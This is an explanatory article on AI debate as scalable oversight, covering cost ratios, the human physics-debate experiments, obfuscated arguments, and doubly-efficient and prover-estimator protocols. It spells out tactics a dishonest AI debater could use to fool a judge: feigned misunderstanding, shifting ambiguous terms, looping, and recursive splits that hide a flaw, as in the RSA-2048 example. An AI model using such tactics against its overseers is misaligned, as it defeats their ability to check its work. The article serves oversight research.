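# When honest strategies cost more than dishonest ones in adversarial oversight

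## What it means for honesty to cost more

Adversarial oversight is a way to supervise work that is too long or difficult for the supervisor to check alone. Parties with opposed interests examine the work, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or a simple program, decides between them based on what they reveal. Courts have long used this idea. AI safety researchers have adopted it because AI systems now produce code, proofs and research faster than people can review them.

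The honest party's task is to defend the correct answer or expose a wrong one. The dishonest party gains if the judge accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The labels refer only to these roles, so someone who files a mistaken bug report in good faith, hoping for a reward, still counts as the dishonest party.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes AI debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge picks the winner. The honest debater defends the right answer or attacks a wrong one, while the dishonest debater tries to persuade the judge to accept a false one. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price is a public estimate of the event's probability. The honest party trades to move the price towards the truth, the dishonest party profits from keeping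 it at a false level, and the judge is whoever acts on the price.

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find out whether its safeguards hold. The honest party has to find the weaknesses before someone exploits them, the dishonest party gains if an unsafe system passes as safe, and the judge decides whether to release the system. In an audit, an inspector examines someone else's records, systems or models. The inspector is the honest party, a developer or model with something to hide is the dishonest party, and the judge is the regulator, customer or court that relies on the findings.

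### Three kinds of cost and one ratio

Both sides spend compute, checking effort or capital to take part. Compute is the processing time an AI system uses to build or refute an argument. Checking effort is the time people spend reading, reproducing and deciding. Capital is money a participant has to put at stake, and tying it up has a cost even when all of it is returned. A bond, for example, is money that a participant deposits with a claim or challenge and loses if it proves wrong. Arbitrum, a network that executes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and then reports the results to it, requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, to post a report. An honest poster gets the bond back, but by Arbitrum's estimate the same money could earn 3% to 4% a year elsewhere, so tying it up costs roughly 108 to 144 ether a year.

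The cost ratio is what the honest party must spend to win, divided by what the dishonest party spends. If an employee falsifies a safety report in one hour by altering a few test results, and an auditor needs forty hours of repeating tests to find the alteration, the ratio is 40. If the auditor instead receives ten reports and cannot tell which one is false, checking them all takes 400 hours and the ratio rises to 400, although each report is no harder to forge or check. The ratio also depends on prices. If an AI agent forges the report in the first example for a dollar and the auditor charges $100 an hour, the ratio in money is 4,000.

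*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes a case from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At thirty minutes of an engineer's time per finding, the review cost $128,000, or about $400 for every dollar spent on scanning. Nobody in that case was lying, but a dishonest party could buy text at the same price. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) also points out that an author structures an argument only once, while the work of verifying it is repeated by every reader who wants to check it.

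Designers of dispute systems usually quote the inverse ratio, which divides the attacker's cost by the honest party's. Arbitrum calls this the "resource ratio", and its proposed value of 6.46 means that attackers spend $6.46 for each dollar of successful defence, a cost ratio of about 0.15. That figure assumes very high transaction fees. The *BoLD FAQ*, which covers Arbitrum's BoLD dispute protocol, gives a target of 10.

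### How high costs defeat honesty

An honest party can lose even when a correct rebuttal exists, because finding it would take more compute or money than the party has. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in AI debate: a dishonest debater can use an efficient strategy to force its opponent to solve an intractable problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater has the resources to find. *BoLD* (2024), the paper behind Arbitrum's protocol, describes the equivalent in contests over money, which it calls a resource exhaustion attack. It recommends making the attacker commit far more than the honest side needs and letting honest participants pool their funds.

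In other cases the honest party could win, but the reward does not cover the cost. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, trust it, or verify it at a cost c. Let p be the probability that the paper is right, V the value of a right result to the reader, and D the damage from relying on a wrong one. Verifying is at least as good as ignoring only if p ≥ c/V, because below that the paper is too likely to be worthless. Verifying is at least as good as trusting only if p ≤ 1 − c/D, because above that the paper is probably right anyway.

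If V and D both equal 100 hours of the reader's own work, a forty-hour check is worthwhile only if p is between 40% and 60%, and a fifty-hour check is never worthwhile. The reader could still find the error but has no reason to look for it. When cheating is rare, this becomes the verifier's dilemma, in which checkers stop checking because it costs money every time but pays only when it catches something.

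The honest side can also win every dispute but exhaust the judge in doing so. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg describes the strain that false security reports put on curl, the open-source data-transfer tool whose development he leads. The project was receiving about two reports a week, of which about 5% turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for thirty minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. The team therefore worked 30 to 240 person-hours on reports for every genuine vulnerability. It had seven members, and the part-time ones might have three hours a week for the project.

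The false reports did damage even though they fooled nobody. Banning the senders achieved little because a banned user can open a new account the next day, as LWN reported. curl ended its cash rewards early in 2026. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes one account that filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes at QEMU, an open-source program that emulates computer hardware.

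Better reports have not relieved the pressure. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, of higher quality than ever, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that working hours might have to be cut back. In October Stenberg estimated that each issue took hours to days of work, and that good reports took longer than bad ones. An overloaded judge may also leave. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models peer review when AI makes papers easy to produce, and assumes that reviewers give their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. When they expect it to contribute less, they withdraw, which can amplify the loss. Checking can therefore become unmanageable and unrewarded once the judge is exhausted, even where it was neither at first.

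### The hope that lying is harder

"AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) is based on the opposite expectation. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though it adds that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. The intuition is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In the paper's example, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The honest player usually won informal games of this kind.

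"AI Safety via Debate" reports one computer experiment, in which two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Both programs could do the same amount of search for each move. The result is therefore evidence that honesty can win when both sides have the same amount of computation, but it doesn't show what happens when the honest side needs ten or a thousand times as much.

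The expectation looks weaker on some tasks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, notes that a critic sometimes has to derive the answer independently before it can tell that the opponent's answer is wrong. This is much harder than pointing to one bad step, and it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) requires a debate procedure to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters, and to keep it the best strategy when the debaters have realistic limits on computation. The 2018 claim is best treated as an assumption to test in each setting.

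Cost is also separate from persuasiveness. Many of the low-effort reports that curl received named functions that did not exist and crashes that did not happen, and they convinced nobody who looked at them. A lie that takes more effort to construct may convince people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that in some debates a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer, and Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. An honest debater with unlimited compute could find the flaw, state it plainly and still lose to a judge with this bias, and reducing the cost ratio would not help.

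Much depends on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the result in its title by keeping the debater the same and varying the judge. Plausible text also takes longer to dismiss. Bennée describes a report of nearly 4,000 words, with its own test program, about what happens when QEMU receives corrupted data. The report seemed persuasive, and it would probably take a specialist to decide whether the fault mattered.

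### Growth and guarantees

A large enough budget can cover an honest strategy that always takes 40 times as much work as a dishonest one. But if that ratio multiplies each time the problem gets a little bigger, the work will eventually exceed any budget. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, distinguishes the two cases by how the work grows with the size of the problem, n.

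Polynomial growth is no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². Comparing every clause of a contract with every other takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 clauses and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. With exponential growth, adding one to n multiplies the work. If a debater splits a claim into ten subclaims (smaller claims it depends on), then splits each of those into ten, and so on, there are a million subclaims at the sixth level.

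In an example from Irving and colleagues, the judge's job is easy but the honest debater's can be impossible. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after n rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. The judge needs only simple arithmetic and that one test. An honest Alice has to know the true counts, and the best algorithm the paper cites needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps to find them, which is about a million for n = 40 and a trillion for n = 80. A dishonest Bob only has to pick a half n times. The 2018 theory set this difficulty aside by allowing the debaters unlimited computing power.

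*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to succeed in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The definition of success depends on whether the claim is true.

Completeness is the guarantee that the judge accepts a true claim when the honest party defends it, whatever the opponent does. Suppose a lawyer correctly claims that a long contract has no clause permitting early termination. Under a complete procedure, the lawyer can win by answering honestly, however many objections the opponent raises. Soundness is the guarantee that the judge rejects a false claim when the honest party opposes it. If clause 214 does permit early termination, an honest critic can show it to the judge, who then rejects the lawyer's claim. A procedure needs both guarantees, because a judge could satisfy completeness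 alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim. Human judges are inconsistent, so the definition allows for some error. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can reduce it.

A judgement query is one question put to the human judge. "Does clause 214 permit early termination?" is one query, and asking the same about each of 500 clauses takes 500 queries. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) observes that all earlier theoretical work on debate models the judge as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer without showing its reasoning. In this model, the number of queries measures how much of the judge's time a procedure uses. The 2023 paper aims for a number that stays the same however long the contract is.

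*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, the number of bits the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, where each step combines two earlier values, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. For a billion steps, the total is 33. So the judge's time need not be the obstacle even on enormous problems, but the proof again gives the debaters unlimited computing power and puts no limit on how much of it the honest one has to use.

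## How a debater can hide a flaw cheaply

Debate saves the judge's time by showing only one line of argument out of many. In recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims that together imply it. The opponent picks a subclaim to dispute, and the debater splits that one in turn. This continues until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge to check, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

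Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program relies on). The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle that by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

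The method works because if the subclaims imply the claim and the claim is false, at least one subclaim must also be false. An opponent who picks a false subclaim every time will end at a false statement that the judge can recognise. If all the subclaims are true, every path ends at a true statement. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Beth Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in its head while the other looks for a leaf with a flaw in it. If a capable opponent searches the tree and ends at a sound leaf, the judge has evidence that the whole tree is sound. Reaching a leaf at the sixth level takes only six choices, even if that level has a million leaves.

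### Why the guarantee needed unlimited compute

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate lets a judge with polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof relies on the honest debater picking a false subclaim at every level. With unlimited compute, the debater can work out which subclaims are false. With a realistic amount of compute, it may have good reason to think the main claim is false and still have no idea which of the ten subclaims is false.

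Barnes and Christiano expected AI debaters to have limited compute, but hoped they would have concepts clever enough to guide them through arguments far too long to write out. A comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post about the assumptions behind debate, states explicitly that the debaters must be powerful enough to find the full tree of subclaims.

The scoring rules also matter. In the post's version of the game, a debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal and loses two if the opponent then rebuts it. A debater who spots a lie therefore risks two points to gain one, because the liar may answer with another convincing lie. By the post's rough estimate, these scores favour honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie would not be enough.

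### The experiments with human debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people stood in for the AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued in front of a judge who did not, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

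At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts. The debates did not work reliably, even after the team brought in smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters were too good at evasion. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice were denser in some places. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a related way to stall, in which a debater keeps making plausible claims that need long rebuttals, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

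The team responded with a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then listed objections to each other's arguments. Each debater could concede or challenge the objections to their own argument. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate mainly on the final round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. A later version also let debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer, because true claims can still mislead.

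Narrowing the debate in this way made ambiguous language more useful to the dishonest debater. In another iceberg problem, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. "Its displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and air together, which does not. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputed the increase, then switch to the ice and air together if the honest debater disputed the spill. The honest debater did not have enough space to explain the trick.

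The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot adapt its answer to the attack. If it says that "displacement" refers to the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the ice and air together, the honest debater attacks the claim that the two together sink lower, since the air escapes. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

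A person can't be copied, so when an answer surprised the opponent, the human debaters could instead return to the earlier round, settle what the statement had meant and replay the debate from there. Another design used a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check, though this result also assumes unlimited compute.

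A dishonest debater could also loop, asking the same question whenever it could choose the next branch, so that the debate never reached a statement the judge could check. Barnes and Christiano describe payments to recurse, a rule under which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither debater will give up the points, the debate ends. If both will, one is chosen at random.

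The team also had to change how it scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it scores lower on average.

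The team also accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

These rules dealt with evasion, ambiguity and looping, but they still relied on the honest debater knowing where to attack. Barnes and colleagues had already seen the honest side fail to find the flaw in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. The honest side argued that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the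 mistake.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only evident way to find the flaw in any of them was to look at every statement in the argument tree.

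In outline, their recipe has the dishonest debater rely on subclaims that even it cannot evaluate. The debater supports its answer with a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim in the same way, and repeats the process many times. Either it ends up defending something true, or it collects enough false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

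Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where the effect can be calculated exactly. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into two statements, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. It then splits both statements in the same way, leaving one false statement among four. After ten rounds, there is one false statement among 1,024. An opponent who knows only that the conclusion is false can give each statement only about a 0.1% chance of being the flaw.

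Barnes and colleagues give a less formal example that involves counting. Both debaters know how many items a large collection contains, but can only estimate the numbers in its parts. The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. The opponent's estimates are too rough to show which half is overstated, so it picks one at random, and the dishonest debater spreads the remaining excess again. The expected excess is one item after three choices and 1/128 of an item after ten. By the time the part is small enough to count, the stated number is probably correct.

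Giving both sides the same knowledge does not solve this, because a debater who makes an obfuscated argument does not know where the flaw is. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers an AI system computes while it works. That would help expose an error the opponent knows about.

### The factoring example

The clearest example comes from arithmetic. A composite number is the product of two smaller whole numbers, as 91 is 7 × 13. A computer can show that a very large number is composite without finding its factors. Finding them is much harder, and much of modern cryptography has depended on that difficulty.

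Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a composite number 2,048 binary digits long and a well-known factoring challenge. The honest debater says the number is composite, and supports this with a test for composite numbers and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it is prime and splits the argument into two claims, that the number has no prime factor smaller than some value X and that it has none larger than X. The debater chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side.

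Both debaters know that at least one of these subclaims is false, since the number is composite. But a debater who could always tell which one was false could factor the number. Its smallest factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, and each correct answer would halve the range in which a factor could lie, so about 1,024 answers would find one. The honest debater therefore has to be able to factor the number to be sure of winning, while the dishonest one only has to choose a value for X.

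*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the theory of debate, extends the example from two ranges to many. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a long list of intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater has to search the intervals to find them.

This prevents recursion from saving work as intended. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each step needs another 1,000 smaller steps to justify it. If the honest debater knows which step to dispute, the debaters only have to write out 2,000 steps: the 1,000 main steps and the 1,000 beneath the disputed one. Otherwise, the honest debater may have to go through all one million smaller steps.

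Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in a real debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is correct, but little evidence that the dishonest argument is.

"Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" proposes another defence. The honest debater secretly chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. A confident wrong answer disproves the copy's claim that it can tell. This defence needs test questions that have known answers but look just like the real ones, and for some problems nobody can produce them easily. For certain proof-of-work puzzles, the kind that cryptocurrency miners solve, it is hard to find even one puzzle together with its answer. A reader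 also pointed out that the copy could reply that it does not know. The response from the post's side conceded that it had no useful way to formalise the similarity between the test questions and the real one.

### What it costs to search at random

A debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can only check steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 different steps finds the flaw 10% of the time. Finding it 90% of the time takes 900 checks. If the argument is twice as long and still has only one flaw, the debater needs twice as many checks for the same chance of finding it.

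In a recursive debate the imbalance is greater, because the dishonest debater never has to write out the whole tree. If it splits each disputed claim in two, it writes 20 subclaims over ten rounds. The full tree has 1,024 leaves, and the honest debater must check about 922 of them to have a 90% chance of finding a single flaw. If writing a subclaim takes as much compute as checking a leaf, the honest debater needs about 46 times as much compute as its opponent. With twenty rounds, the dishonest debater writes 40 subclaims and the honest one checks about 944,000 leaves, for a ratio of nearly 24,000. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) warns of this kind of growth, in which an honest debater might need exponentially more compute than its opponent.

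Arguments that fail only when they contain many errors are much easier to test. If the conclusion failed only when at least 50 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 100 random checks would find at least one error in a failed argument more than 99% of the time.

### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

A judge could refuse to believe any long argument whose conclusion depends on every step. This would preserve soundness, since obfuscated arguments would no longer win, but not completeness, because the judge would also reject the many honest arguments that have the same form.

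Barnes and Christiano drew up partial honest trees for comparison. One had around 30 statements with less than half of it expanded. Another had more than 20 and had reached a checkable statement in only one branch. The debaters also disagreed only slightly over the checkable statements, and in the first tree their probabilities differed most at roughly 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably expecting too much of the judge.

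Small doubts add up quickly when a conclusion depends on many statements. If there are 30 independent statements and the judge is 96% sure of each, the chance that all are true is only 29%. That chance rises to 74% if the judge is 99% sure of each, and to 97% if the judge is 99.9% sure.

The debaters' statements do not help the judge much. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere but cannot say where. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

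Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of dishonesty. An obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but so may an honest one, because an expert who relied on intuition has to replace it with steps a layperson can follow. An example from the discussion under their post is an expert who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but the expert has no argument for it that a judge could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

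### Which arguments the judge can trust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge may only be able to trust an argument if a random search would expose its flaws. Such an argument is either small enough for the debaters to find a single error, or stays correct unless it contains many errors. Debate might still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the compute available for training the debaters. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

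In complexity theory terms, this limits debate to problems in MA, rather than PSPACE and NEXP. In MA, a prover supplies a polynomial-length proof and a checker that may use random choices verifies it in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough compute to check every step, the debaters can write out their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human check them. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, also has a debater write out the full argument. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but penalises arguments that are too sensitive to small errors.

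Researchers still disagree about how often real AI systems would meet the problem. Commenting in 2025 on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes gave two reasons it might be rare. First, obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, and Barnes thought it plausible that the 2020 recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Second, there may usually be a compact honest argument that does not depend on every step. The honest debaters in the experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translated examples, but that they might be uncommon.

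A reply under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that milder cases are common but manageable. When someone asks for the best option, a debater can easily offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. The opponent can usually win by using more resources, so the judge can test the answer by giving each side extra resources in turn and seeing whether the result changes. Factoring is harder to handle because a search reveals almost nothing until it finds a factor.

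Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the danger more seriously. They point out that obfuscation emerged naturally in the 2020 experiments and consider it likely in some settings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes avoiding obfuscation as an area of active research.

The evidence from 2020 is suggestive but limited to worked examples on a small set of physics questions. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments. Barnes warned that AI systems might be better at the tactic than people are. In a 2025 reply to Barnes, Irving judged later experiments too underpowered to detect the problem.

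## Making debaters write out the whole argument

A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument with little work by leaving most of it unwritten. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this advantage with doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater writes out every step before the other responds. It is called doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

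The method starts from a procedure that a person could in principle follow to answer the question, such as written instructions for reviewing a contract. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two payments, and others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. The first debater carries out the procedure and records the result of every step in a transcript, predicting the judge's answer for the steps that need judgement. The second debater looks for a step whose result does not follow from the earlier results it uses, and tells the judge where it is. The judge checks that one step against those earlier results, and the first debater loses if it is wrong.

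A first debater who is right can write an accurate transcript, and every step will pass. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, as in recursive debate, and the second debater can find that step by carrying out the procedure.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let T be the number of steps in the full procedure, and l the length of the longest question it puts to the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the following for a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question:

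- An honest debater needs time of order T log T. "Of order" means up to a constant multiple that does not depend on T. The factor log T, about 20 when T is a million, covers the work of keeping track of positions in the transcript.
- The judge needs time of order l log T, enough to look up the relevant entries and read one question.
- The number of judgement queries is constant. In this protocol it is at most one, however large T is.
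- The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited compute.

Unlimited compute does not help the opponent, because a wrong step is wrong however cleverly the opponent chose it. In slides for a 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an honest debater needs an amount of compute comparable to what solving the problem directly would take.

The RSA-2048 trick fails under these rules. A debater who claims the number has no factor below X would have to write out a check that proves it, and trying every candidate would take more steps than any computer could perform. The honest debater's test for composite numbers is short enough to write out in full.

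Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a recursive version for procedures that need little memory. The first debater states only the computation's state halfway through, the second says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. Honesty still takes time of order T log T, because the second debater can run the computation and see which half is wrong. So recursion is safe when the debaters can run the whole computation, but it caused problems in the 2020 experiments because the honest debaters could not evaluate the subclaims.

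### A contract that takes a million steps

Suppose reviewing a long contract means answering a million questions that each take a person one minute. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to answer them all, while the judge in the debate answers only one.

The debaters save no work, since each has to go through all million steps. If running an AI system for one step costs a tenth of a cent, one debate costs about $2,000, and training on 10,000 such contracts costs $20 million. The judge would need only 167 hours to give answers for all 10,000 debates. The developers need human answers only during training. Afterwards, they would run the debate without a judge and trust the first debater's output unless the second reported a flaw.

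The ratio of the honest debater's effort to the dishonest debater's depends on which of them goes first. If the dishonest debater goes first, it can't save effort by filling the transcript with nonsense, because an opponent who checks from the beginning will stop at the first wrong step. The dishonest debater would have to write 900,000 correct steps to make the opponent check that many. The ratio therefore stays near 1 in this case, whereas it was nearly 24,000 in the recursive debate with twenty rounds.

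A dishonest second debater can name a step at random with almost no effort, while the honest first debater has to produce all million steps. The honest debater does vastly more work, but still only roughly as much as it takes to answer the question properly. That work slightly more than doubles when the procedure doubles in length, and a cleverer opponent cannot increase it.

The main restriction is that a person with enough time must be able to check the transcript. The debaters may propose the solution themselves, for example a plan for finding out whether caffeine improves learning, but they must also write out a justification that a person could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI systems may perform computations that have no transcript a person could check. Their proof also assumes that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question.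 It treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so it offers no protection against wrong answers to questions that people systematically get wrong.

### Judges who do not always agree

People often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A second protocol in the 2023 paper therefore treats each human answer as a random draw. At each step, the first debater states the probability of a yes, say 75%. The debate cannot continue without a definite answer, but neither debater should be able to choose it. Separate copies of the two debaters therefore each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the recorded answer is yes if the result is at most 0.75. As long as one of the numbers is random, the other debater cannot steer the outcome.

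The second debater can stop the debate if it thinks a stated probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debater who leaves one study out of a review of caffeine research and states a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the review. The judge's side then asks many raters whether they see one. If about 75% of them do, the first debater wins, and otherwise the second does.

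Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the theorem also requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, a condition related to the stability condition in later protocols. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if shifting the probability of every answer by a small amount shifts the probability of the final result by at most K times that amount. If the procedure picks one clause at random and reports a person's opinion of it, K is about 1. If it approves a contract only when 1,000 separate answers are all yes, K is about 1,000. In that case, lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.99% lowers the chance of approval by 9.5 percentage points, which is 950 times the change in each answer.

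The number of judgement queries grows with K², and the honest debater's time grows with K² T log T. The saving in the judge's time disappears once K reaches about the square root of T, which is 1,000 when T is a million steps. The guarantee is also weaker than before. The judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, so reaching 99% reliability by majority vote could take well over a hundred debates.

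The constant number of queries can also be very large. With the figures in the proof and K = 1, settling one dispute takes 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million, which is more than it would take to ask every question in the million-step contract once. The proof only has to show that the number does not depend on T, and a practical version might need far fewer answers. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows, but is little help in estimating how many raters a real debate would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the result, with different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

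### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how little the judge needs to read. For a written-out computation of a million steps, the judge needs only the 23 bits described earlier. Other debates leave the judge with more to check at the end, and the paper's main idea is to have the debaters do that work too. One debater writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict, and the other points to an error. If the judge's checks would have taken m steps, the judge reads only log₂ m + 3 bits.

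As a result, for every problem that debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, the judge needs to read only log n bits, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the input. The judge cannot do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and accepts being wrong a third of the time, still needs about 17.

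Unlimited compute matters for the most general of these results, which covers problems in PSPACE, because honest play there can take exponential time. When the debaters write out an ordinary computation, an honest debater only has to carry it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read this little in general when debaters have realistic limits, and whether debates between language models follow the same pattern.

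Counting bits also understates a human judge's work. Checking a logical AND takes three bits and almost no thought, but a one-bit answer about a contract may require the judge to read several clauses and think about how they fit together.

### Replacing the opponent with random checks

Doubly-efficient debate still requires one honest debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that both AI systems have suitable incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them tells the truth. Equal abilities matter less here, because an honest debater who can run the procedure and predict the judge's answers will beat even an opponent with unlimited compute. But if both debaters want the judge to accept a bad contract, the second can report no error.

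Chen and colleagues therefore use a single AI system, the prover. It carries out the procedure and sends the judge a short fingerprint of all its questions and answers, so that it cannot change any of them later. It then gives a compact cryptographic proof that these answers lead to its conclusion. The judge answers a random sample of the questions and compares the results with the prover's.

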